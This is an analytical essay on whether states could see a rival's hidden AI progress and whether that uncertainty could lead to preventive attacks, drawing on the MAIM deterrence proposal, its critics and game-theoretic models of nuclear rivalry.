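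A state could observe much more if its rival cooperated. In monitored data centers, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work. But in *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points out that the resulting records could also show how a laboratory organizes its research and how quickly a state could mobilize its chips. Better analysis would make cheating easier to catch, but it would also let inspectors infer more secrets from the same records. A state that feared this would restrict access, leaving its rival with more doubt. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between verification and secrecy in arms control generally. Here, inspectors could also store the records and analyze them later with better AI.

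### How capable are its unreleased models?

Computing power is a useful but imperfect guide to capability. OpenAI's GPT-5 was better than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, at many tasks, including coding, but probably took less computation to train (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025).

Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous collection of text, then refine it in post-training, for example by having it practice reasoning problems. In an illustration from Epoch, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. New post-training methods could reach the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training, which would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million.

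An observer who ranked the two models by the size of their final training runs would have put them in the wrong order. OpenAI's total spending on computing for research rose from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, because experiments also use chips. An observer who tracked that spending would have correctly concluded that OpenAI was advancing, but would have learned nothing about either model. A developer can also make a finished model more capable without a new training run, by giving it more computation for each answer.

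Outsiders can test a model once a company sells access to it, but the tests show only the minimum that the company can do. In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results from a model it had not released. Foreign governments without a source inside the company learned of those abilities when OpenAI chose to announce them. Companies also disclose less about how they build their models than they once did. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that in 2020 OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data.

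A model's capabilities can be hard to measure even with access to it. METR, an organization that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, said in May 2026 that its tests were unreliable for models that could handle tasks taking a skilled person more than 16 hours. A state whose spies stole such a model would also struggle to measure it.

### How far does AI speed up its research?

Research speed matters because AI that improved AI could give one state a sudden lead. An outside observer can't tell whether a person or a machine designed an experiment, and the available measures of how much research AI does come from the laboratories. Anthropic, an American developer, said that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. It used its own models to rate the work.

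A foreign government could try to steal more detailed records. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend deterrence by sabotage, describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax. But the records would have to show how much AI had sped up research, which the laboratory itself may not know. If AI writes most of a company's code but people still wait weeks for experiments to finish, research may be only slightly faster.

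### What does it use the models for?

A state could move a model from customer service to planning cyberattacks without changing anything a satellite could photograph. Daley compares AI with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Missile silos are much easier to monitor because they stay in one place and have no civilian use. AI clusters are also large and fixed, but the same chips can serve commercial products, intelligence agencies and armed forces.

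Informants and intercepted messages can reveal some military uses of AI, and an attack using it may expose others, but neither gives dependable warning. A government may not decide how to use a system until it has finished building it, so there may be no plan for a rival to discover.

### The critique of deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that states often could not tell when a rival was making such a bid. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute the argument to Jason Ross Arnold.

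Arnold doubts that a state can judge a rival's progress from its chips and data centers alone, since new algorithms and better use of data can matter as much. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials in January 2025 because it performed well despite using much less infrastructure than American models. A government watching only hardware could miss such an advance. It could also mistake a large purchase of chips for a bid for superintelligence when the rival was only preparing a national cloud service.

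He also expects progress to come in bursts, perhaps too fast for intelligence agencies to recognize and act on. The agencies would have to watch many laboratories, some spread over several sites. Spying might also provoke the rival, because an agent who can measure its progress can often steal its methods. The rival would also have good reason to spread false information to make itself look further behind than it was.

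DeepSeek's success shows that a government can overlook a rival's AI progress, but it does not show that the progress was impossible to observe. Arnold quotes an article that faults American intelligence for not going beyond initial research into the company. If the article is right, a more determined effort might have given some warning.

### The defenders' reply

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that poor observation and sudden breakthroughs would make conflict more likely, but argue that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM. Their proposal includes inspections and talks about which projects states would not tolerate, and they think fear of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept both.

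This is a good answer to anyone who blames MAIM for the uncertainty, but it does not show that a threat of sabotage can work before the inspections exist. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that frontier data centers are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. That helps a state find its target, but the state must also know when the project there has become dangerous.

"Superintelligence Strategy" defines an "intelligence recursion" as AI systems developing their successors without people, and says that most projections give it months to years to produce superintelligence. If a state had a 20 percent chance each month of discovering a recursion under way, it would have a 74 percent chance of finding out within six months, but only 36 percent within two. Whether the state gets enough warning therefore depends on how long a recursion takes, which nobody has yet observed.

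### Why is there no equivalent of fissile material?

Nuclear programs have a physical measure of progress. A bomb needs a minimum quantity of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can weigh what a country has. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said that Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium could yield as many as ten bombs. Governments that disagreed about Iran's intentions could still refer to the same figure for its stockpile.

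No agreed number marks the point at which AI would become decisive. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that plans to stop dangerous projects by force assume a level of progress that states can recognize and interrupt. Existing proposals for international agreements limit the computation used to train one model, but the limits differ a thousandfold. Of the four that Koopmanschap and Barten list, the strictest bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, another sets the limit at 10²⁵, and two set it at 10²⁷. All four were chosen to prevent catastrophes in general, rather than to identify when AI would become decisive.

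The table shows how long a site would take to reach each limit if every chip ran at the top speed that Epoch uses for an H100, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Real training runs take longer.

| Proposed limit | Site with 10,000 chips | Site with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 14 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 6 days | 14 hours |
| 10²⁷ operations | 19 months | 2 months |

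A site with 10,000 chips is about the smallest that satellites can find reliably. Such a site could exceed the strictest limit on training computation overnight but would need more than a year and a half to reach the loosest. Present surveillance might therefore be nearly good enough to enforce the loosest limit but almost useless for enforcing the strictest. Better training methods would make any limit out of date, since a developer could reach the same capability with less computation.

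Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat tied to "AGI", a vague term for AI as capable as people, would mean little to a rival. They instead draw the red line at an intelligence recursion carried out by a huge fleet of AI systems. Extreme cases would be clear, but if the share of research that AI leads rose from 26 percent to 50 and then 80, with people checking less of it each year, two governments with the same records could disagree about when a recursion had begun.

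They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But a blackout would be obvious to its victim. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, likewise notes that nuclear deterrence responds to a clear event, a nuclear attack. A vague threat can deter an act that everyone would notice, but it is harder to apply to gradual progress inside a laboratory.

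In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, doubts that superintelligence will arrive at a single moment that states could watch for. He expects it to come through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. If he is right, a state could observe every step of a rival's progress and still not know which one had put it in danger.

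Physical evidence left some nuclear questions open too. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt it could accept, not on a technical calculation. With AI, governments would have to make the same decision without agreeing on what they were trying to detect.

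### Detection and stages

For AI, the detection probability p in Debs and Monteiro's model is the chance that a state finds a rival's main site, learns that the site is training a new model, and recognizes the project as a bid for decisive capability. Suppose the first step has a 95 percent chance of success, the second 50 percent if the first succeeds, and the third 30 percent if both do. Then p is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 14 percent. Peace required 87.5 percent in the main example, so p would be far too low even though the chance of finding the site is above that threshold.

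Ordinary AI work would also cause false alarms. If a rival has 50 large data centers and one houses the feared project, a warning sign that appears at 80 percent of dangerous sites and 10 percent of harmless ones would flag about five harmless sites on average. A flagged site would have only a 14 percent chance of housing the project.

Applying Bas and Coe's stages to an AI program requires deciding where one stage ends and the next begins. In stage one, people might still direct the research while AI helps. In stage two, AI would recursively improve itself. A decisive capability would correspond to the finished weapon. The declining state's chance of learning the rival's stage in each period, σ, would then depend mostly on informants and stolen records. Suppose a period is three months and σ is 0.3, within the range Coe suggested for nuclear programs. If stage two takes six months on average,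 the rival has about a 77 percent chance of finishing before the declining state learns that stage two has begun. If stage two averages two and a half years, the chance is about 27 percent.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest at the end of the program. Bas and Coe assume that everyone notices a finished nuclear weapon at once, so each period without one is reassuring, but a state might keep a decisive AI system secret. The table uses the earlier example of a program that is hard to start, with a 10 percent chance per period of leaving stage one and a 30 percent chance of success in stage two. It assumes that silence is equally likely before and after the rival succeeds.

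| Periods of silence | If success would be visible: chance the rival is in stage two | If success would be hidden: chance the rival has already succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 3% |
| 5 | 20% | 26% |
| 10 | 24% | 54% |
| 20 | 26% | 84% |

When success is visible, the declining state's suspicion levels off at 26 percent, but when success is hidden, the state becomes increasingly convinced that it is already too late. Both results also assume that the state knows how fast the program moves, and no finished AI program exists from which to estimate that speed.

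Complete secrecy may be hard to keep. Companies earn nothing from a breakthrough that stays in the laboratory, so commercial competition brings many advances into public view. But a government that took over a project to gain an advantage over its rivals would have much less reason to reveal its success before it was ready to use it.

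## Would hidden AI progress give states the same reason to strike?

A government that cannot see how far a rival's AI has advanced has some reason to fear a hidden shift in power. It has reason to attack only if it also expects to lose a great deal from that shift, thinks an attack would work and can accept the consequences. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) note that researchers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. They put Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end, and Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash at the low end.

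### What makes an attack more likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which a state might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

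RAND published a later version under the title *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its four variables:

- **The expected shift in power.** The risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that these will come fast and last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, leaders may think they have time to catch up.
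- **How well an attack would work.** An attack that would not stop the rival's progress is not worth making.
- **What an attack would cost.** Dispersed and hardened data centers would make one more expensive.
- **Whether conflict seems inevitable.** Leaders may expect a war later, or expect the rival to make excessive demands once it is stronger.

The first three correspond to the effect of militarization (E), the number of periods a strike gains (N) and the cost of preventive war (C) in Debs and Monteiro's model. Fearon's model has no equivalent of the fourth, because in it a stronger rival always presses its advantage. In reality, Britain's leaders would presumably fear an American superintelligence much less than China's leaders would.

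Secrecy affects all four variables by changing what leaders expect. One uncomfortable consequence, according to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is that the better officials understand how powerful AI could become, the more reason they may see to attack. But leaving them uninformed would not remove the danger, because a government that first learned what AI could do from a rival's demonstration would have little time to negotiate.

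### The case for threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage in their MAIM proposal to keep the peace by deterring states from making a bid for dominance. Rivals could disable a project covertly, by degrading a model's training, or openly, by damaging buildings and equipment.

This is close to Debs and Monteiro's result for a visible program, in which a credible threat of attack deters the target, so no attack is needed. The same conditions apply here. The rival must notice the project in time, which is doubtful given the state of AI monitoring. It must also be willing to attack, the attack must set the project back, and the target must end up worse off than if it had never tried.

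Mazarr thinks MAIM fails the second condition. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. This objection is strong against a plan to stop a country's whole AI industry, but weaker against MAIM's narrower aim of stopping one dangerous project, which might depend on a few large sites.

He also argues that the threat could speed up the race, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack. In Bas and Coe's model, a much faster program usually provokes an earlier attack, but a state that thought it could finish before its rival next decided whether to attack would have good reason to try.

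Mazarr's last objection is that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, neither superpower could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so striking first was pointless. MAIM relies on each side being able to strike first. He expects that two sides watching each other for a danger neither could define would end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

### Is the shift in power large enough?

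In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds the commitment problem especially severe. Treaties normally hold because other countries can punish a state that breaks them, but by definition nobody could punish a state with a decisive advantage. Its rivals might accept its superintelligence if it could guarantee to share the benefits and leave them alone, but it has no obvious way to do so.

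How much this matters depends on whether superintelligence would be decisive. Delaney thinks a country that developed it alone would have a better than even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. In reply, a reader who had also studied the question put the chance below 10 percent, because almost none of the proposed weapons would reliably destroy a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

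In the running example, an unarmed target gets 0.2 of the pie in the second period. If AI let it take everything, E would be 0.8. If AI has a 50 percent chance of being decisive and otherwise changes nothing, the expected value of E is 0.4. If the chance is 10 percent, it is 0.08. With C at 0.2, a declining state that was certain of the program would attack in the first two cases but not the third. Two governments with identical intelligence could therefore choose differently if one agreed with Delaney and the other with his reader.

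OpenAI has also treated the question as open in *AI and International Security*, a paper it published in February 2026. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) judged that AI had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because it was not capable enough or because nobody had found the right way to use it. Many of the senior national security figures they interviewed thought military adoption of AI would be the deciding factor. One of them, the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, compared a military that cannot adopt AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

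The same paper shows how the shift could still be very large. Missile submarines deter an attack because they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster by 2030, the field would make what used to be a century's progress by 2040, while the navy would still be sending out submarines designed for the old rate of progress. This example is not a forecast, and sensor research also needs trials at sea, which AI may not speed up as much.

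Governments act on their beliefs about AI, right or wrong. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible but warn that adversaries could attack because they fear one. Another of Delaney's readers expects governments to underestimate AI instead, because superintelligence might look to outsiders mostly like a useful commercial product, and its military uses might grow too gradually to alarm anyone.

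### The cost of attacking a nuclear-armed rival

Iraq in 2003 could not retaliate against American cities, but the United States and China can each destroy much of the other. A war between them could therefore harm each country far more than the other's AI would.

In Powell's version of the commitment problem, when both states are patient, the declining state attacks only if D × (1 − C) > C, where D is the fall in its chance of winning and C is the share of the value in dispute that war would permanently destroy. If war destroyed half of that value, D would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible, so no shift in power would be large enough to justify attacking.

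A declining state loses less from sabotage than from war, provided the sabotage does not lead to war. Suppose it loses 0.02 if the rival does not retaliate. If the rival does, a nuclear war follows and the declining state loses another 1.5, nearly all of the 1.6 it would get from two periods of peace. If x is the chance of nuclear war, the expected loss from sabotage is 0.02 + 1.5x. The table shows the largest x that a declining state would accept if it were certain that the program existed and that sabotage would stop it.

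| Chance that the rival's AI would be decisive | E | Highest acceptable chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 4% |
| 50% | 0.4 | 25% |
| 100% | 0.8 | 52% |

Few leaders would knowingly accept a 25 percent chance of nuclear war, and the model probably understates what they would lose. It represents nuclear war as a large loss within a two-period game, but a real nuclear war would also destroy what later generations would have had. Patell and Guest still think adversaries might risk nuclear war if they believed their country's survival was at stake.

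The prospect of heavy losses in war therefore favors peace, or attacks too limited to start a war. But a state may still attack on weak suspicion. If x is 5 percent, sabotage has an expected loss of 0.095. With E at 0.4, the declining state attacks once it thinks there is a 24 percent chance that the program exists. The lower a government thinks the risk of escalation is, the more likely it is to sabotage a harmless project.

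### What would survive a strike?

Debs and Monteiro's two-period game assumes that an attack always stops the program. A trained AI model is a collection of numbers, which its developer can copy and store in several places. The researchers also know how they made it. Destroying one data center would not destroy the model or the knowledge of how to make it.

If the program survives half of all attacks, the attacker prevents a loss of 0.4 only half the time, so the expected benefit falls to 0.2. In the middle row of the table, the highest acceptable chance of nuclear war falls from 25 percent to 12 percent.

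An attack that works may also delay the rival only briefly. If each attack delays it by two years, the declining state must attack about ten times to hold it back for twenty years. At a 5 percent risk of nuclear war each time, the total risk is about 40 percent. If each attack delayed the rival by five years, four would be enough and the total risk would be about 19 percent.

Hendrycks and Khoja draw their red line at a huge fleet of AI systems doing research, which would need enormous computing power. Because chips are harder to replace than files, an attack might delay a project that depends on one giant site much longer than it would delay a finished model that could run on chips elsewhere. That gives the attacker a reason to strike early, when it knows least about what the project is for. Israel faced a similar choice about striking the Osirak reactor.

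An attack could also make the rival more determined and its program harder to observe. Iraq's nuclear effort became more focused after the raid on Osirak. If a foreign government wrecked a commercial AI laboratory, the laboratory's home government might take over the work, spread it across hidden sites and stop publishing anything about it.

### When the program pays for itself

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the target incurs a cost k when it starts a weapons program, and the fear of losing that investment deters it. But companies build AI to make money, and if the earnings exceed the costs, k is negative. Debs and Monteiro do not work out that case, so what follows is an inference from their model.

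Suppose the program earns the target 0.1 more than it costs, so that k is −0.1, and leave everything else in the running example unchanged. The payoffs over two periods become:

| | Declining state attacks | Declining state holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Target builds | declining state 1.4, target 0.5 | declining state 1.2, target 0.9 |
| Target does not build | declining state 1.4, target 0.4 | declining state 1.6, target 0.4 |

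The target now does better by building whether or not the declining state attacks. The declining state sees the program and attacks, because 1.4 is more than 1.2. War is therefore certain even though the program is completely visible, whereas full visibility guaranteed peace when k was 0.05.

Hiding the program does not change this result. The declining state knows that its rival has every reason to build, so it attacks even if it finds no evidence of a program. Spies can only tell it how far the program has progressed. Bas and Coe's model, in which the program costs nothing and the target always builds, therefore describes commercial AI better than Debs and Monteiro's. In that model, better intelligence detects more programs but does not deter states from starting them.

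The result depends on the target keeping its earnings after an attack. Suppose instead that the program costs 0.05 and brings in 0.15 only if nobody attacks. An attacked target ends up with 0.35, less than the 0.4 it would get by not building, so the threat deters it again. Real AI companies fall somewhere in between, because they earn money from existing models while spending heavily on data centers that will take years to pay for themselves. A threat to destroy the new data centers might deter companies from building them, even if it could not make them regret having entered the business.

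The model also understates the harm an attack would do, because an unarmed target in it is no better off at peace than at war. A real country would lose lives and property. In the example, any extra harm above 0.1 would restore deterrence.

A payment could work where a threat does not. If the declining state could commit to paying the target for not building, the target would want at least the 0.1 it gives up, and the declining state would pay up to 0.2, the cost of the war it avoids. If the program earned 0.3 instead of 0.1, no payment would satisfy both states. They would then have to separate the profitable uses of AI from the dangerous project and ban only the project, which is difficult when the same chips and models serve both.

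Whether AI will pay for itself is uncertain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Ferguson (2026) considers a case in which companies invest $9 trillion over five years. A 10 percent return would require $900 billion of profit a year after energy and depreciation, which he says implies $2.7 trillion of revenue. Costs would then be $1.8 trillion a year, and revenue of half the target would not cover them. Ferguson thinks the target is very ambitious.

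Deterrence, however, depends on what companies and governments expect when they decide to build. Investors who wrongly expected a profit would be as hard to deter as investors who were right. A collapse in investment would make deterrence easier, because a government that continued alone would be paying for a program that earned little, as in the nuclear case.

### Would the leader or the follower attack?

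The declining state in an AI race could be the country that is ahead and fears losing its lead, or the country that is behind and fears falling further behind.

Burdette and Demelash think the leader's attack is the more likely of the two. A likely reason is that a country that already has AGI knows what it can do, so it is less likely to underestimate E. Its AI might also help it defend against retaliation, which would lower C. Bas and Coe explain the Musket Wars the same way, arguing that tribes with muskets attacked before others could get them. Yet when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it did not attack the Soviet Union. An AI leader would also have to attack a rival that already had nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union did not have until 1949.

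For the follower, the danger comes from what the leader might do with its advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence also make the race dangerous. If superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to survive, then China cannot let the United States win. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to race for that advantage, but it has less force if China doubts that the advantage exists.

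Ferguson, a historian, thinks China may be close to acting. He compares its position to the Soviet Union's between 1945 and 1949. His main evidence is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. China had nothing comparable, and he thinks Xi Jinping could reasonably fear a disastrous cyberattack. On his account, the risk grows the longer China waits.

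He expects an attack aimed at Taiwan rather than at American data centers. China could seek control of the Taiwan Strait and of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. It might begin by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, leaving the United States to decide whether to resist. Control of TSMC would give China the chips it lacks and deny them to the United States. American data centers would keep the chips they already have, so the attack would limit the growth of the American lead without removing it.

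Ferguson's evidence does not clearly suggest that a strike is likely soon. He cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. A follower that expects to catch up that quickly has less to fear than one that expects to fall further behind. The Soviet Union waited out the American nuclear monopoly and tested its own bomb. Ferguson would reply that the Soviets could count on American restraint, which he sees less of today. China's claim to Taiwan is also older than the AI race, so a move against the island would not by itself prove that AI was the cause.

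Chinese views matter more here than American ones. Mazarr says most reports agree that Chinese experts do not think China is approaching a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. It also predicts that China will follow American projects closely, because American security is probably too weak to keep Chinese spies out. If so, China could see American progress better than the United States could see China's. China might then be slow to fear American AI but quick to notice if its doubts proved wrong.

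A state that fears losing can also race more recklessly instead of attacking. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the result a "suicide region," in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. "Preemption" in the commentary means releasing an unfinished and unsafe AGI before the rival does, not striking the rival. The chance of catastrophe does not hold either side back, because a rival's unsafe AGI would expose it to the same danger.

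That last step works only if the rival is likely to go ahead anyway. Suppose winning is worth 1, defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0, and mutual restraint is worth 0.5 to each state. If releasing the AGI carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, going first is worth 0.2. Holding back is worth 0.5 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it does not. Going first is therefore better only if the state thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to release. At that level of risk, mistrust could lead both states to release even though each would hold back if it had evidence that the other was waiting, and hidden progress makes such evidence hard to get.

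### Seeing more

Verification, through inspections or monitoring of chips, raises p. Patell and Guest explain that, to feel safe, an adversary would need evidence that the AI systems it knew about could not or would not help to attack it, and that there were no powerful systems it did not know about. Checking that no such unknown systems exist could require tracking most of the computing power in a country.

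Delaney supports more transparency but warns that it could backfire, since a government that learned more about a rival's AI might become more worried. In the sabotage example, suppose 10 of 100 rivals have a dangerous project, and the declining state attacks a rival only when it is at least 24 percent sure that the rival has one. Without inspections, it sees a 10 percent chance for each rival and attacks none. Perfect inspections would reveal the 10 projects, and it would attack them all. Inspections would prevent these attacks only if the 10 rivals gave up their projects because they expected to be caught, and commercial earnings make that less likely.

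Inspections can also expose secrets that help an attacker choose its targets, as Iraq feared. AI inspections would work best if the two governments first agreed on which projects to allow, because a rival that found permitted work would then have a reason not to attack.

### Promising restraint

The remedy that Patell and Guest examine would reduce what rivals fear from E. The United States would try to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, which they call "trampling," even if it became able to. Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja do not consider whether a state could build such trust deliberately.

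A small amount of trust could be enough to prevent an attack because trampling happens only if several things go wrong. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get one, and a 50 percent chance that it would then trample others. The combined chance is 15 percent. If the rival would lose 0.8 by being trampled, its expected loss is 0.12, more than the 0.095 it expects to lose from carrying out sabotage. Halving the last probability cuts the expected loss to 0.06, so the rival no longer has a reason to attack, even though it still thinks the United States might trample others.

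They raise serious objections to their own proposal. One, which they call the power shift problem, is that a promise that binds a government today may not bind it once it is much stronger. Another, the type shift problem, is that a government's intentions can change, through an election or because power changes the people who hold it.

A state cannot prove its good intentions by spending money. In most theories of signaling, a sincere state can distinguish itself by spending an amount that an insincere one would not. But avoiding a preventive war would be worth more to an aggressive leader, who could go on to dominate everyone. Suppose avoiding war is worth 0.2 to a restrained leader and 0.6 to an aggressive one. The restrained leader would spend at most 0.2, and the aggressive leader would match it, so the spending would reveal nothing.

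Only penalties that depend on later behavior can distinguish a state that will keep its promise from one that won't. One suggestion is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. But assets worth 5 percent of today's economy would be worth only 0.5 percent of an economy ten times larger, and an aggressive superpower might take the chips back.

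Other measures would make a promise harder to break. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their AI systems should behave. Delaney suggests an AI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would have to be sure that nobody had altered the model later. Some of these measures could even alarm rivals, who might take new rules for AI-derived weapons as a sign that such weapons were close.

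Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain both that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use it. Their argument depends on rivals being uncertain about both. Uncertainty often makes war more likely in the nuclear models, but here it could mean that a modest promise is enough to reassure a rival.

### Riding out a rival's lead

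In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States prepare to live through the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes. Their strategy draws on measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They say the strategy would not try to win the race to AGI or restrict its pace.

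In the models, defenses against a rival's AI weapons lower E, because the United States would lose less if the rival got ahead. A sturdier AI industry reduces what an attacker can achieve, so attacking becomes pointless. Mazarr proposes a similar strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It combines resilience with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and promises not to attack the other side's AI projects.

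Resilience can mean hardening data centers or hiding them, and the two affect the risk of war differently. If hardening makes an attack succeed only half the time, then in the running example the declining state prevents an expected loss of 0.2 at a cost of 0.2, so it gains nothing by attacking, even with proof. Hiding or dispersing data centers, which Mazarr also recommends, lowers p. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while k is still 0.05 and strikes still work, the chance of war in Debs and Monteiro's game rises from zero to about 82 percent. A state that wanted to protect its data centers without alarming its rival would therefore do better to harden them openly than to hide them.

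Such preparations are hard to time, because hardening takes years and a rival that saw its chance to attack disappearing might attack before the work was finished. The United States would also have to guess what future AI weapons it needs to defend against. The strategy is safest if AI advances gradually, but a preventive attack is least likely in that case anyway.

### An agreement between the United States and China

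In June 2026 Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China, and he doubted that their May summit in Beijing had done much to reassure Xi. He urged both countries to start negotiating an agreement and to keep models as powerful as Mythos from spreading to others. He argues that the Soviet Union put off serious arms talks until it had caught up with the United States, but that China should want them now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable.

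Ferguson's reasoning explains why the weaker side might want limits, but the leader, the United States, would have to accept them too. It would give up some of its lead in return for China's promise not to attack, and China would have to trust the United States not to resume the race later. Both promises have the same commitment problem that an agreement is supposed to solve.

A channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents would require much less trust. If a large training run failed, the company might not know at first whether a fault or a foreign attack had caused it, and under MAIM its government would have reason to suspect an attack. A quick exchange of information could stop that government from retaliating for an accident. The channel would not reveal how far either country's AI had advanced.
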